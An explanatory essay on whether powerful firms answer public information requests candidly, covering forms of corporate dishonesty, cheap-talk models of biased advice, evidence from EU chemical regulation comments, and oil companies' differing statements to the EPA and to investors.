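# Do Public Information Requests Get Honest Answers from Powerful Firms?

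## Kinds of public information request, and what counts as an honest answer

Governments, legislatures and civil society groups regularly ask companies for information in public. For example, a ministry consults on a draft rule, a committee calls a chief executive to testify, or a campaign group sends out a questionnaire. A public information request is any such open invitation or demand, and a submission is a written answer to it, from a firm or from anyone else. In a freedom-of-information request, by contrast, a citizen asks a government for its records. Firms in oil, chemicals, tobacco and, more recently, artificial intelligence have all received public information requests.

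People who request information usually need it. To write a workable safety or pollution rule, officials have to know how large the harm is, what causes it, what could reduce it and what each remedy would cost. On most of these points, the firms that will have to obey the rule are the best informed. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how US regulators get information from industry, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) trace this advantage to the ordinary course of business, since firms run their own tests, hear complaints from customers and workers, and own the production line. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about the health risks of vinyl chloride, decades before government knew or could have known. Firms tend to have an even greater advantage on remedies. A carmaker can work out what a design change would cost and how long it would take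 to reach the factory, while an outsider mostly has to guess.

The same firm has a stake in the decision. Once a regulator learns that a cheap filter exists, it can require the filter, and the firm can't take the information back. So Coglianese and colleagues expect firms to share accurate information readily when it helps their case, and otherwise to withhold it, slant it or never collect it. But firms in the same industry can have different interests. A firm that can control a hazard cheaply may gain by telling the regulator, since the resulting rule will hurt its competitors more.

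### Four ways of asking, and the legal order

Consultation on a proposal is the most formal voluntary channel. In *Ticking the Boxes*, a commentary on the use of AI in rulemaking, Aida divides the US version, notice and comment, into three steps: the agency gives notice of a proposed rule, takes public comments, and publishes a final rule with replies to the significant ones. Companies and their trade associations send the largest share of comments in most rulemakings, and some of these comments are hundreds of pages long.

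An accurate submission can still mislead officials if they read only a summary of it. *Better consultations, better evidence* (Colson and Geeson, 2017) reports 22 interviews for Britain's medicines regulator, including eleven with civil servants and ten with outsiders who had answered consultations. Staff log each response in a table with a summary of two or three lines, and most lead policy officials work from these summaries. A caveat on page 40 may therefore never reach the person who decides.

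An agency issues a request for information, or RFI, before it has proposed any rule. It publishes questions and invites facts and views. The replies can shape what the agency proposes, and they tend to range more widely because there is no draft to discuss.

Legislators invite executives to hearings, send them written questions afterwards, and write to firms on their own initiative. Civil society groups (campaigners, university teams and coalitions of investors) mostly use surveys, putting the same questions to every large firm in an industry and publishing the results, often as a ranking. These groups have no legal power to compel answers, and a firm that ignores them risks only embarrassment.

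Voluntary requests get answers only from those who choose to respond. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed about 1,800 water systems in 2000, 69% responded. That is a high rate for a survey, but the systems that didn't respond may have differed from those that did. Coglianese and colleagues warn that firms may be most willing to volunteer information when they differ from their competitors. They also question whether voluntary disclosure is always freely given. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority to inspect cigarette plants in the 1990s, but the head of Philip Morris agreed to give FDA staff a tour of one, most likely hoping to prevent or soften regulation.

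A compulsory request is a legal order to answer, such as a subpoena or a reporting requirement, with penalties for refusing or answering falsely. Agencies can issue one only where the legislature has authorised it, and they have to know what to ask for, because firms seldom volunteer more than the order covers. With many other requests, answering is a condition of getting or keeping a benefit, such as permission to sell a drug. The US Office of Management and Budget estimated in 2003 that 38.4% of authorised federal information collections were mandatory, 21.9% were voluntary, and 39.7% were conditions of a benefit.

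The table gives the usual position in the United States. Practice varies between agencies and between committees.

| Channel | Who asks | Must the firm answer? | Does the answer become public? | What can a false answer cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, or notice and comment | A department or regulator with a proposal | No | Yes, as a rule, sometimes with redactions | Prosecution for a knowing lie about an important fact; lost credibility |
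| Request for information (RFI) | An agency that has not yet proposed a rule | No | Often; the agency decides | As for notice and comment |
| Legislative testimony and letters | A committee or a single legislator | Usually not, though committees can issue subpoenas | Testimony usually; letters vary | Prosecution for lying under oath or to a committee inquiry; bad publicity |
| Civil society survey | A campaign group, research team or investor coalition | No | The organiser decides | Mainly reputation |
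| Compulsory request | An agency, court or legislature with legal authority | Yes | Often not, or only in part | Fines or prison |

Much of the criminal risk comes from section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement about a material fact in a matter before the federal government can face up to five years in prison. In Congress, the law covers committee investigations and reviews, but perhaps not replies to an ordinary letter from one member.

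### Six failings that go by the name of dishonesty

Suppose a safety agency asks a battery maker how often its cells catch fire and what a fix would cost. The firm's files record 40 fires, nearly all in one older model. Its engineers expect the fix to cost $2 a cell. It has run four laboratory studies, and one of them found that the fault is getting worse. The firm could fail the agency in at least six ways:

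- False statement: it writes that it knows of five fires.
- Misleading true statement: it writes that its newest model has never caught fire, and does not add that the model went on sale last week.
- Exaggerated forecast: it predicts that the fix will cost $20 a cell.
- Selective disclosure: it sends the three reassuring studies and keeps the fourth.
- Refusal to answer: it declines to give any number of fires, citing trade secrets.
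- Speaking through others: it pays a motorists' club to write, in the club's own name, that the rule would ruin its members.

Only the claim of five fires is plainly a lie in the everyday sense. The remark about the newest model is paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Artful Paltering* as using truthful statements to leave a false impression. They treat it as a form of deception distinct from lying and from passively leaving something out.

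Courts draw similar distinctions in investors' lawsuits, and their terms are useful here even though the law they apply concerns the sale of shares. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a fuel oil storage company whose offering documents did not discuss a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous court, illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents would be a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert would be a half-truth. Under the anti-fraud rule in dispute, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission.

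The battery maker's three studies are close to that border. If the firm writes "here are our test results" in its covering letter, the agency will assume there are no others, and the selection becomes a half-truth. If it writes "here are three studies", it is closer to merely staying silent. Either way, the agency lacks the study it most needs. Withholding information can do as much harm as lying. When Eli Lilly applied for US approval of the drug Oraflex, it did not disclose overseas deaths linked to it. Coglianese and colleagues note that by the time the company pleaded guilty and withdrew Oraflex, the drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States.

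When a firm openly refuses a request, the asker at least knows that something is missing. A regulator can see at once that a firm has not replied, but will find it extremely difficult to prove that a reply is evasive.

Forecasts raise a different problem because nobody can call them true or false when they are made. A forecast of twenty dollars might be the honest top of a wide range, but it isn't candid if the firm expects a much lower figure. Outsiders can rarely see what the firm expects.

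It is often proper for a firm to speak through others. The civil servants whom Colson and Geeson interviewed often found trade associations' responses the most influential, because the associations tended to supply the most evidence in a usable form. A firm deceives when it hides that it is behind a response. Several staff at the medicines regulator found it hard to tell who had sent a response. Britain's Department of Health asks respondents to place themselves in a list of stakeholder groups, which helps identify honest respondents but would not expose the motorists' club.

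### Candid answers, strategic answers and policy advice

An answer is candid if it is accurate and leaves out nothing the firm knows to be important to the question. In July 2022, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas in the United States, proposed making a similar standard a general legal duty. Anyone communicating with it on a matter in its jurisdiction would have had to give accurate information and omit nothing material. The proposal would have extended a narrower rule for certain sellers of electricity, which FERC staff noted had been in force in various forms for nearly 20 years. After receiving 36 comments, FERC withdrew the proposal in *Duty of Candor* (2025), but stressed that its existing rules against untruthful and incomplete statements still applied.

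A strategic answer is one that the firm has shaped to influence the asker's decision. It can still be candid, because candour depends on what the answer contains rather than on its purpose. A low-cost firm that reports a hazard to burden its rivals may be telling the whole truth. Coglianese and colleagues also describe firms that occasionally disclose something against their own interest so that officials will believe them at other times.

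An uncandid answer may not be strategic. Companies told Colson and Geeson that the hard part of responding was gathering views from different departments, sometimes in different countries, and settling the disagreements between them. A fact that an engineer knows can easily fail to reach the person drafting the reply, which makes it unclear whether the firm knew it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telecoms, has a workable standard for the cases it investigates or adjudicates. A firm must have a reasonable basis for believing that what it writes is correct and not misleading, and must take steps to find out, so it cannot plead ignorance if it never asked its engineers.

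Much of what firms submit is advice with few checkable facts. "Congress should set one national standard" cannot be false in the way a count of fires can. The FCC left most rulemakings out of its truthfulness rule partly because, as it explained in the Federal Register (2003), they typically involve broad discussion of policy. It also did not want to discourage participation by encouraging disputes over the parties' truthfulness. As of August 2026, the rule, *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission*, still mainly covers investigations and adjudications.

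Advice can still lack candor, because it also conveys facts. The reasoning in another investors' case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), applies fairly well here. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the court that anyone who states an opinion affirms at least the fact that she holds it. The opinion may also contain a factual claim, as when a chief executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology". And it may imply that the speaker has looked into the matter.

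A firm might urge a regulator to require a particular filter to protect rivers. The recommendation is uncandid if the firm's managers privately think the filter is useless, or if they present as considered judgment something they never studied. It is also uncandid if they don't mention that the firm already uses the filter and its competitors do not, since the rule would put those competitors at a disadvantage. According to Kagan, an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker knows of some fact on the other side. Candour is a stricter standard, because an official deciding on the filter would also want to know the important contrary facts.

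### Four tests of candour

Judging a firm's candour usually requires comparing its submission with what the firm told another audience, its private records, what later happened, or an outside check.

Firms can have incentives to tell different audiences different things. In patent applications, tobacco companies boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine levels, and the FDA later used those applications to argue that cigarettes were drug delivery devices. If a battery maker tells a regulator that a cost is $20 but tells its shareholders it is $2, at least one figure is wrong, unless the two questions or the dates differed. The comparison doesn't show which, because a firm can understate a cost to investors as well as overstate it to a regulator. Matching figures are weak evidence of honesty, since a firm can give both audiences the same false figure.

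Private records come closest to showing what people inside a firm knew, and when. Documents from smokers' lawsuits helped the FDA learn what tobacco firms knew. The EPA waived penalties for firms that handed over studies of toxic substances they had previously failed to disclose, and it received 11,000 studies. Some firms said that the reporting rules had been unclear and that they had not meant to obstruct anyone. The existence of the studies doesn't show whether this was true. A memo may also record one employee's view that colleagues had good reason to reject. Internal papers tend to surface through lawsuits, leaks and amnesties, so they are a poor guide to how common concealment is among firms that never faced any of these.

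Comparing a forecast with what later happened shows how wrong it was, but not why. The battery maker's estimate might prove ten times too high because its engineers found a cheaper method the following year, or because the agency softened the rule after reading the comments. A single error therefore shows little, though a long run of errors in the forecaster's favor is harder to attribute to chance. Some forecasts can't be tested at all, because if a frightening estimate persuades the agency to drop the rule, nobody learns what the rule would have cost.

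An outside check, by a laboratory, an inspector or an analyst reworking the figures, tests whether an answer is true, regardless of what the firm believed. The easiest check is to ask the firm to show how it reached its answer. The civil servants in Colson and Geeson's interviews wanted sources, methods, calculations and sometimes raw data, and could not use analysis that they could not verify. Checking from scratch is much harder. David Kessler, who ran the FDA during its tobacco investigation, had a laboratory test tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times for signs of added nicotine, then spend weeks looking for particles of mica that might have carried it. Neither effort produced anything useful, but the agency found far better evidence inside the industry, so a check that finds nothing does not clear the firm. Inspectors also need access. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the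 EPA asked several dozen chemical plants to let it examine their security, but it had little legal power to insist, and a few cooperated.

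## What a regulator can infer from an interested firm's advice

An official who has to decide soon can rarely compare a firm's submission with its private records, and she can't wait to see how its forecasts turn out. She has only the firm's advice and a fair idea of what the firm wants. Economists have worked out how much she can learn from these two things. They call advice "cheap talk" when it costs the adviser nothing to give and the listener can't check it, which is often true of firms' policy advice.

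### How bias blurs a firm's answer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose the sender is a firm that owns a factory, and the receiver is a regulator who must decide how much of a pollutant the factory may release, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right limit depends on facts that only the firm knows. As far as the regulator can tell, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her loss is the square of the distance between the limit she sets and the right one. The firm's loss is the square of the distance between the limit she sets and the firm's ideal limit, which is higher than the right one by a fixed amount b, its bias. Both sides know b, which is 0.1 in this example.

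The firm can't credibly report the exact figure. If the regulator took reports at face value, a firm that knew the right limit was 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the limit it wanted. She expects this, so she subtracts 0.1 from the reported figure. The firm then adds 0.2, she subtracts 0.2, and the exaggeration keeps growing.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the firm says only whether the right limit is below or above some cut-off x. After "below", the regulator's best choice is the middle of the lower range, x/2. After "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. For this to work, a firm exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal limit, x + b, has to lie halfway between the two limits on offer:

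x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The regulator sets a limit of 0.15 if the firm says "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it says "above 0.3". If the right limit is 0.25, the firm would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". If the right limit is 0.35, the firm would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above". In both cases it would gain nothing by lying. The unwelcome message, "below 0.3", is also the more precise one, because it narrows the answer to less than a third of the scale.

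With this much bias, the firm's messages can distinguish at most two ranges. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, derives a rule for the cut-offs: each is twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 4b. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the last. At b = 0.1, three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. A firm with a smaller bias can distinguish more ranges, with three at b = 0.05 (cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47) and seven at b = 0.01.

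At b = 0.25, the cut-off reaches zero and the firm conveys nothing. Even a firm that knows the right limit is 0 would like 0.25, so it is equally happy with 0 and with 0.5, the limit the regulator sets when she has learned nothing. With any larger bias, it strictly prefers 0.5, and all firms give the same message whatever they know.

At b = 0.1, the crude message still cuts the regulator's expected loss from about 0.083 to about 0.031, or by 63%. The firm's expected loss falls by the same amount, because it always equals the regulator's plus b². If the firm could bind itself in advance to tell the whole truth, its expected loss would fall further, from about 0.041 to 0.01. It can't do this with words alone, because once it learns the facts it will be tempted to exaggerate, and the regulator knows that.

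Sobel and Crawford showed that this pattern holds for a wide class of preferences. In any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone), the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected proof, so the theorem stands. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the regulator ignores the firm and the firm, knowing this, has no reason to say anything informative. At b = 0.1, then, the regulator can learn at most whether the truth is below or above 0.3, and she may learn less.

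A regulator can sometimes learn more by asking a firm to compare options. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, wants to sell one, and doesn't care which. The buyer learns nothing when this seller says "You should buy." But the seller gains nothing by lying about which good is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. A firm that dislikes two proposed rules equally might likewise give an honest opinion on which would prevent more accidents. This honesty may be fragile, though, because if one rule is slightly cheaper for the firm, it has a reason to recommend that one whatever the accident figures show.

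Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, give three general remedies for a biased expert: talking for longer, writing a contract with the expert, or asking more experts. A public consultation does the last of these.

### Why advice against interest deserves belief

*Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2024) models a consultation in which a regulator must authorise or ban a product. The product brings economic benefit V and causes expected damage D to health and the environment. The regulator should authorise it if the ratio r = V/D is at least 1 and ban it otherwise. The advisers know both V and D, but the regulator knows neither.

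Each adviser values an authorised product at V − αD and a banned one at zero, where α is the weight it puts on damage. It therefore favours authorisation whenever r is at least α. A firm's weight, αF, is below 1, so it favours some products that do more harm than good. An environmental NGO's weight, αO, is above 1, so it opposes some products that do more good than harm. A public authority, such as the chemicals agency of an EU member state, has a weight αG between the two, and the regulator doesn't know whether αG is above or below 1.

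The regulator faces the same problem whether these weights reflect selfishness or honest mistakes. A firm may underestimate the damage its product does, and an NGO may underestimate the benefits.

The game runs in four steps:

1. Chance determines r.
2. The advisers learn V and D, and the regulator doesn't.
3. Each adviser recommends either authorisation or a ban.
4. The regulator decides.

The firm recommends a ban only when r is below αF. Since αF is below 1, r must then be below 1 too, and a ban is correct. If αF is 0.5, for instance, the firm counts each euro of damage as fifty cents, so it asks for a ban only when the benefits are worth less than half the damage. The regulator doesn't need to know the value of αF, as long as she is sure that the firm gives damage too little weight. Similarly, an NGO recommends authorisation only when r is at least αO, which is above 1, so she should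 authorise if it does.

Advice in the expected direction is much weaker evidence. When the firm recommends authorisation, the regulator learns only that r is at least αF, a range that includes some harmful products. If αF were zero, the firm would recommend authorising everything, and the regulator would learn nothing from its advice.

The firm has no reason to mislead the regulator in this game, because it can only recommend authorisation or a ban. If it prefers a ban, recommending authorisation can only bring about the outcome it likes less. In the pollution example, by contrast, it could always ask for a slightly higher limit than it deserved.

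If the firm wants authorisation and the NGO wants a ban, the regulator knows that r lies between αF and αO. She should authorise if the average r across that range is at least 1. In some other models she could do better. Wolitzky shows that two fully informed advisers will both tell the truth if the regulator can threaten to do something they would both hate whenever their reports conflict. She can't make that threat when her only choices are authorisation and a ban, since each would please one of the advisers.

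### A worked example

Suppose r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and αF = 0.5, αG = 0.9 and αO = 1.4. The table shows what each adviser recommends.

| Value of r | Share of products | Right decision | Firm | Authority | NGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 25% | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | Ban | Authorise | Ban | Ban |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5% | Ban | Authorise | Authorise | Ban |
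| 1 to 1.4 | 20% | Authorise | Authorise | Authorise | Ban |
| 1.4 to 2 | 30% | Authorise | Authorise | Authorise | Authorise |

With no advice, the regulator would be wrong half the time. If she hears only the firm, she bans what it wants banned. She authorises the products it wants authorised, because their average r is 1.25, and so is wrong about every product with r between 0.5 and 1, an error rate of 25%.

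When the NGO also advises the regulator, it disagrees with the firm if r is between 0.5 and 1.4. The average r in that range is 0.95, so she bans the product. This is the wrong decision when r is between 1 and 1.4, which is true of 20% of all products. If she instead follows the authority whenever the firm and the NGO disagree, she is wrong only when r is between 0.9 and 1, or 5% of the time.

Hearing the NGO as well as the firm lowers the regulator's error rate from 25% to 20%, but hearing the NGO alone would also have given her 20%, because its weight happens to be nearer to 1 than the firm's. With r spread evenly from 0 to 2, two opposed advisers are exactly as useful as the less biased one alone. Adding the NGO to the firm also changes the kind of error the regulator makes, from letting harmful products through to blocking some good ones. Ambec and Coria point out that a regulator who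 cares much more about one kind of error might prefer to listen to only one side.

The 5% figure also depends on the authority being almost unbiased. If αG were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.4, following the authority would still be the best policy, but the average error rate would be about 11%.

A regulator can also go wrong by following an authority whose bias lies between the firm's and the NGO's. Ambec and Coria prove that following the authority produces fewer errors than ignoring it, but their proof assumes that the regulator's beliefs are symmetric around 1 once the firm and the NGO have disagreed. This is roughly true when those two are about equally biased. Suppose instead that αO is 1.1 and αG is 0.6. The authority still lies between the other two, but following it would produce errors in 20% of cases, compared with 5% if the regulator ignored it and banned the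 disputed products. A regulator should defer to a public body because she has reason to think it is fairly balanced, and its official status is only a rough sign of that.

### The test on European chemicals

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, the European Chemicals Agency can propose adding a very hazardous substance, such as a carcinogen, to an Authorisation List. If the European Commission agrees, industry needs explicit permission to use it. The agency had proposed 202 substances by February 2022, and 120 of them were listed. Ambec and Coria gathered 4,939 comments on the proposals from 1,245 stakeholders and sorted them by hand into those for and against regulation. They compare outcomes for the 201 substances that drew comments, but they count only 106 of these as regulated and don't explain the difference from 120.

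The last two columns below give each group's average support per substance, so a substance with three comments counts as much as one with three hundred. This is why both industry figures can be higher than 3%.

| Group | Comments | Comments favouring regulation | Average support, regulated substances | Average support, unregulated substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industry bodies | 3,610 | 3% | 11% | 4% |
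| National authorities | 671 | 81% | 90% | 78% |
| NGOs and environmental organisations | 658 | 90% | 94% | 92% |

The groups' leanings match the model's assumptions. Industry commented mostly on widely used substances, while NGOs concentrated on more hazardous ones. Substances tended to be more hazardous when at least one industry commenter supported regulation than when industry unanimously opposed it.

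Industry support and national authorities' support were both higher for substances that the Commission went on to regulate, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. NGOs' support hardly differed. This fits the model, in which an NGO's call for regulation is so predictable that the regulator learns little from it. But the same result would appear if the Commission paid close attention to NGOs and they supported nearly everything, because advice that hardly varies can't correlate much with the Commission's decisions.

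The link with industry support becomes less certain after adjusting for how hazardous and how widely used each substance is. The probability of seeing a link this strong by chance, if none existed, rises from 4% to 8% overall, and from under 1% to 6% for national authorities.

These results don't show that the comments changed any decisions. When a substance is very dangerous, the danger may lead some in industry to support regulation and also lead the Commission to regulate. The 2024 version of *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* often refers to the "impact" of comments, but the revision by Ambec and Coria (2026) treats the results only as associations. The data also don't show whether the Commission decided correctly. Testing the model's main claim, that a regulator who follows advice given against the adviser's own interest will be right, would require an independent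 measure of which substances deserved regulation.

Two results fit the model badly. In theory, the regulator should impose a ban if even one firm asks for it, however many others object. In the data, at least one industry commenter supported regulation for 40% of the regulated substances and 52% of the unregulated ones. Substances with an industry supporter were therefore slightly less likely to be regulated, though the difference could be due to chance. The Commission's decisions also matched the overall balance of industry opinion more closely than the views of lone dissenters. Ambec and Coria suggest that a lone supporter may have motives of its own, such as keeping competitors out of the market or raising their costs.

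The other difficulty is who counts as industry. According to the 2024 version, most of the supportive 3% of comments came from "industrial entities" such as the European Trade Union Confederation. A trade union speaks for workers who may have to handle these substances, and Ambec and Coria found that one motive behind the supportive comments was to reduce occupational disease. A union that asks for a carcinogen to be regulated isn't arguing against its own interest. We can therefore learn rather little from the industry figures about the case the theory covers, in which a company that makes or uses a chemical asks the Commission to restrict it.

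The national authorities are also less independent of the other commenters than the model assumes. They supported regulation in 91% of their comments when nobody else from their country had commented, but in only 63% when firms from their country, and no NGOs, had also commented. The authorities may have listened to those firms, or firms may comment on the substances that matter most to the national economy, which an authority would consider anyway.

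### What the model leaves out

Each adviser in the model sends one word, "authorise" or "ban". A real submission can be partly honest, as when the battery maker sends three of its four studies. Ambec and Coria exclude partial disclosure, which simplifies the mathematics but removes much of what makes submissions hard to interpret. Another group of models assumes that firms can hide evidence but can't fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

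The one-word message may also explain an oddity in the European data. Ambec and Coria conclude that if commenting took money or effort, firms with only the predictable thing to say should not comment. Yet industry sent 73% of all the comments, and nearly all of those opposed regulation. Companies presumably thought that their evidence and arguments, or the sheer amount of opposition, would influence the regulator more than a simple "no" would.

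Regulators choose how strict a rule should be as well as whether to have one. When they ask how many parts per million to allow, the firm can shade its answer a little, and the exaggeration in the pollution example returns. A firm's support for a limit is therefore only weak evidence about where the limit should be.

The model's assumptions about the NGO and the authority are also generous, since both see V and D as clearly as the firm does. If an NGO opposes everything it hasn't been able to study, its advice reflects its ignorance as much as its values, and the regulator can't infer a range for r from it.

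The rule about advice against interest depends most on the assumption that the regulator knows which way the firm leans. In the model, she can be unsure how strongly a firm favours its product, and even which way a public authority leans, but a firm's weight on damage is always below 1. This assumption fails for a company that sells a substitute, because it profits from the ban. Suppose such a company recommends a ban whenever r is below 1.6, in the same setting as the worked example. A regulator who mistakes this for a reluctant admission and always follows it will wrongly ban every product with r between 1 and 1.6. She will be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 25% if she listened only to the product's own maker. Before she gives a firm's call for a ban any special weight, she needs to find out what else the firm sells and who its competitors are.

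## Predictions of the cost of regulation

Comparing a firm's forecast with what it told people it wanted to reassure can help show how far the firm slanted the forecast. In 1970 Lee Iacocca, the president of Ford, warned that the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles" and called it "a threat to the entire American economy". He and the chairman, Henry Ford II, told shareholders in Ford's annual report for that year that they had "no doubt that our industry will continue to grow". They pointed out that the industry had grown even in countries where government policy made owning a car several times more expensive than in the United States.

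Coleman (2017) notes in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* that the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Iacocca may have believed both that the law could close car plants and that warnings like his would get it softened. The EPA did later postpone the deadlines several times. Companies with two audiences seldom contradict themselves outright, but they choose what to stress and what to leave out for each. One pair of quotations therefore proves little, and anyone collecting such pairs will pick the most striking, so Coleman counted what a group of companies told each audience about the same rule.

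### Oil companies and the Renewable Fuel Standard

The US Renewable Fuel Standard makes oil companies blend ethanol and other renewable fuels into the petrol and diesel they sell. The EPA sets the required amounts each year, so companies can comment on much the same question every year. From 2010 to 2013, 36 public companies commented. Sixteen opposed the standard, mostly oil companies but also Boeing, Caterpillar and Ford. The other 20 supported it, including ethanol producers and firms that gain from ethanol indirectly. Some companies commented in more than one year, so Coleman had 56 comments, 28 from each side.

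He paired each comment with the first annual report that the company filed after the EPA finalized that year's rule. The EPA's final rules had never differed much from its proposals. When a company filed its report, it therefore generally knew that the rule it had complained about was going ahead, so a softening of the rule can't easily explain a change of tone between the comment and the report.

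One coder read all the documents using a list of 59 codes, each for one kind of statement, and recorded 739 statements. The main comparison uses the 218 that predicted how the standard would affect the company itself. Each code counted once per document, so if a company called the rule infeasible in its introduction, main text and conclusion, that counted as one statement.

The opponents named more than three times as many harms to the EPA as to their investors, and 13 of the 16 opponents named more to the EPA. *Two Audiences, Two Stories*, Coleman's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives averages of about three harms per comment and less than one per annual report. Opponents most often told the EPA that they couldn't comply and that their production costs would rise. Some that called the rule infeasible told investors that they were well placed to meet even the stricter future targets.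 The supporters, by contrast, named slightly more effects to investors than to the EPA.

Shell's US fuel business told the EPA that the standard could "limit the supply of gasoline and diesel fuel", and asked it to lower the targets "to avoid severe economic harm". The parent company's annual report mentioned the standard only as one of several policies expanding the market for biofuels, and said Shell was one of the world's largest biofuel producers. Both accounts could be true, since a mandate can hurt a company's refineries while helping its biofuel plants. But an investor who read only the annual report would not have learned that the standard could hurt the refineries.

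### Does the gap show exaggeration?

Coleman's count has some weaknesses. No second coder sorted the statements to see whether the results would match. The count also doesn't account for the size of the costs, so a company that told the EPA about three small costs and its investors about one ruinous cost would appear to have exaggerated to the EPA. And 33 of the 56 comments date from a single year.

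The ethanol firms, which supported the standard, serve as a control group. If comments to the EPA simply go into more detail about regulation than annual reports do, these firms should have shown the same gap, and they didn't. This check is useful but imperfect, because the standard may create most of a small ethanol producer's market and so take up much of any report it writes, whereas for ExxonMobil it is one rule in one country.

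US law requires companies to tell investors what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A cost that takes up several pages in a letter to the EPA may not be material to a large company. *Puffery or Promises* (Wong, 2017), a reply by a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adds that investor reports often lack the detailed figures on cost and feasibility that an environmental regulator needs. Wong also argues that counting positive and negative statements can't show that any particular statement was false.

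Horowitz (2017), in *More Walk, Less Talk*, attributes the discrepancy more to organisational complexity than to duplicity, based on experience as head of safety, health and environment at the drug company AstraZeneca. Different departments write the two documents. The technical staff who estimate a rule's cost have little contact with the people who deal with investors, and the lawyers drafting the comments don't coordinate with their colleagues. Coleman had allowed for the same possibility in a footnote.

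Separate drafting alone would produce differences in both directions, but among the opponents nearly all the differences were in the same direction. It seems more likely that each department was doing its job, with one trying to persuade the EPA and the other trying to reassure shareholders. The EPA would then receive a slanted forecast even if nobody planned a deception.

The gap also doesn't show which of the two documents was wrong, and the Renewable Fuel Standard did have serious problems. Ordinary cars were not designed to run on petrol with more than 10% ethanol. Petrol consumption had stopped growing in 2008, while the targets in the law kept rising, so that by 2022 petrol would have had to be 25% ethanol. The law also called for 500 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2012, and producers made none. For 2014, the EPA proposed requiring 15.21 billion gallons of renewable fuel instead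 of the 18.15 billion in the law. Oil companies were therefore largely right to call the long-term targets unreachable, and the annual reports may be at least partly at fault for leaving the problem out.

### Why investors tend to get the better forecast

Even so, when the two accounts differ, a regulator has good reason to give more weight to the one for investors. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, investors can sue a company over a false or misleading statement. If a regulation does hurt the company, they can use its own warnings to the EPA as evidence that it never believed its reassurances. Section 1001 makes a knowing lie about an important fact a crime, so Coleman's claim on the blog that there is no penalty for deceiving regulators is too strong. But a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a gloomy forecast was a knowing lie.

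The reasoning about advice against interest applies here too. A company wants its investors to be optimistic, so when it tells them a rule will cost $200 million, it gains little by inflating the figure. General warnings deserve less weight because courts are more forgiving of a failed prediction if the company surrounded it with specific cautions, which gives lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of.

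Inferring anything from a company's silence is riskier. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that Rule 10b-5 doesn't cover pure omissions, and courts dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. Robert Rosen, who reviewed Coleman's study for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, doubts that investors' lawsuits do much to keep companies honest with regulators.

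Some companies have also misled investors. *A Bridge Too Near* (Smith, 2017) describes a BP annual report stating that management believed the company complied with environmental law in all material respects. BP issued the report after corroded pipelines in Alaska had leaked, in one case spilling 200,000 gallons of oil. Shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court allowed the lawsuit to continue. In an earlier case, International Paper praised its environmental record in a document urging shareholders to vote against a resolution, while its annual filing disclosed felony pleas and large fines.

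A regulator can treat a company's comment as the high estimate of a rule's cost and its investor report as the low one, and ask the company to explain the difference. Coleman suggests that agencies invite companies to attach the relevant extracts from their investor reports to their comments.

### How forecasts compare with what happened

Once a rule is in force, researchers can try to measure what it cost and compare that with the forecast. The best-known comparison, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of them and too low for three.

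The forecasts behind these results came from regulators, though people often cite the results as proof that industry exaggerates costs. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's estimates because firms might have overstated costs for strategic reasons. There is less direct evidence on industry's forecasts. A working version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), describes how in 1980 the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecast spending on pollution equipment with reported spending. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The comparison used figures for whole sectors, so it is hard to tell what any one rule cost.

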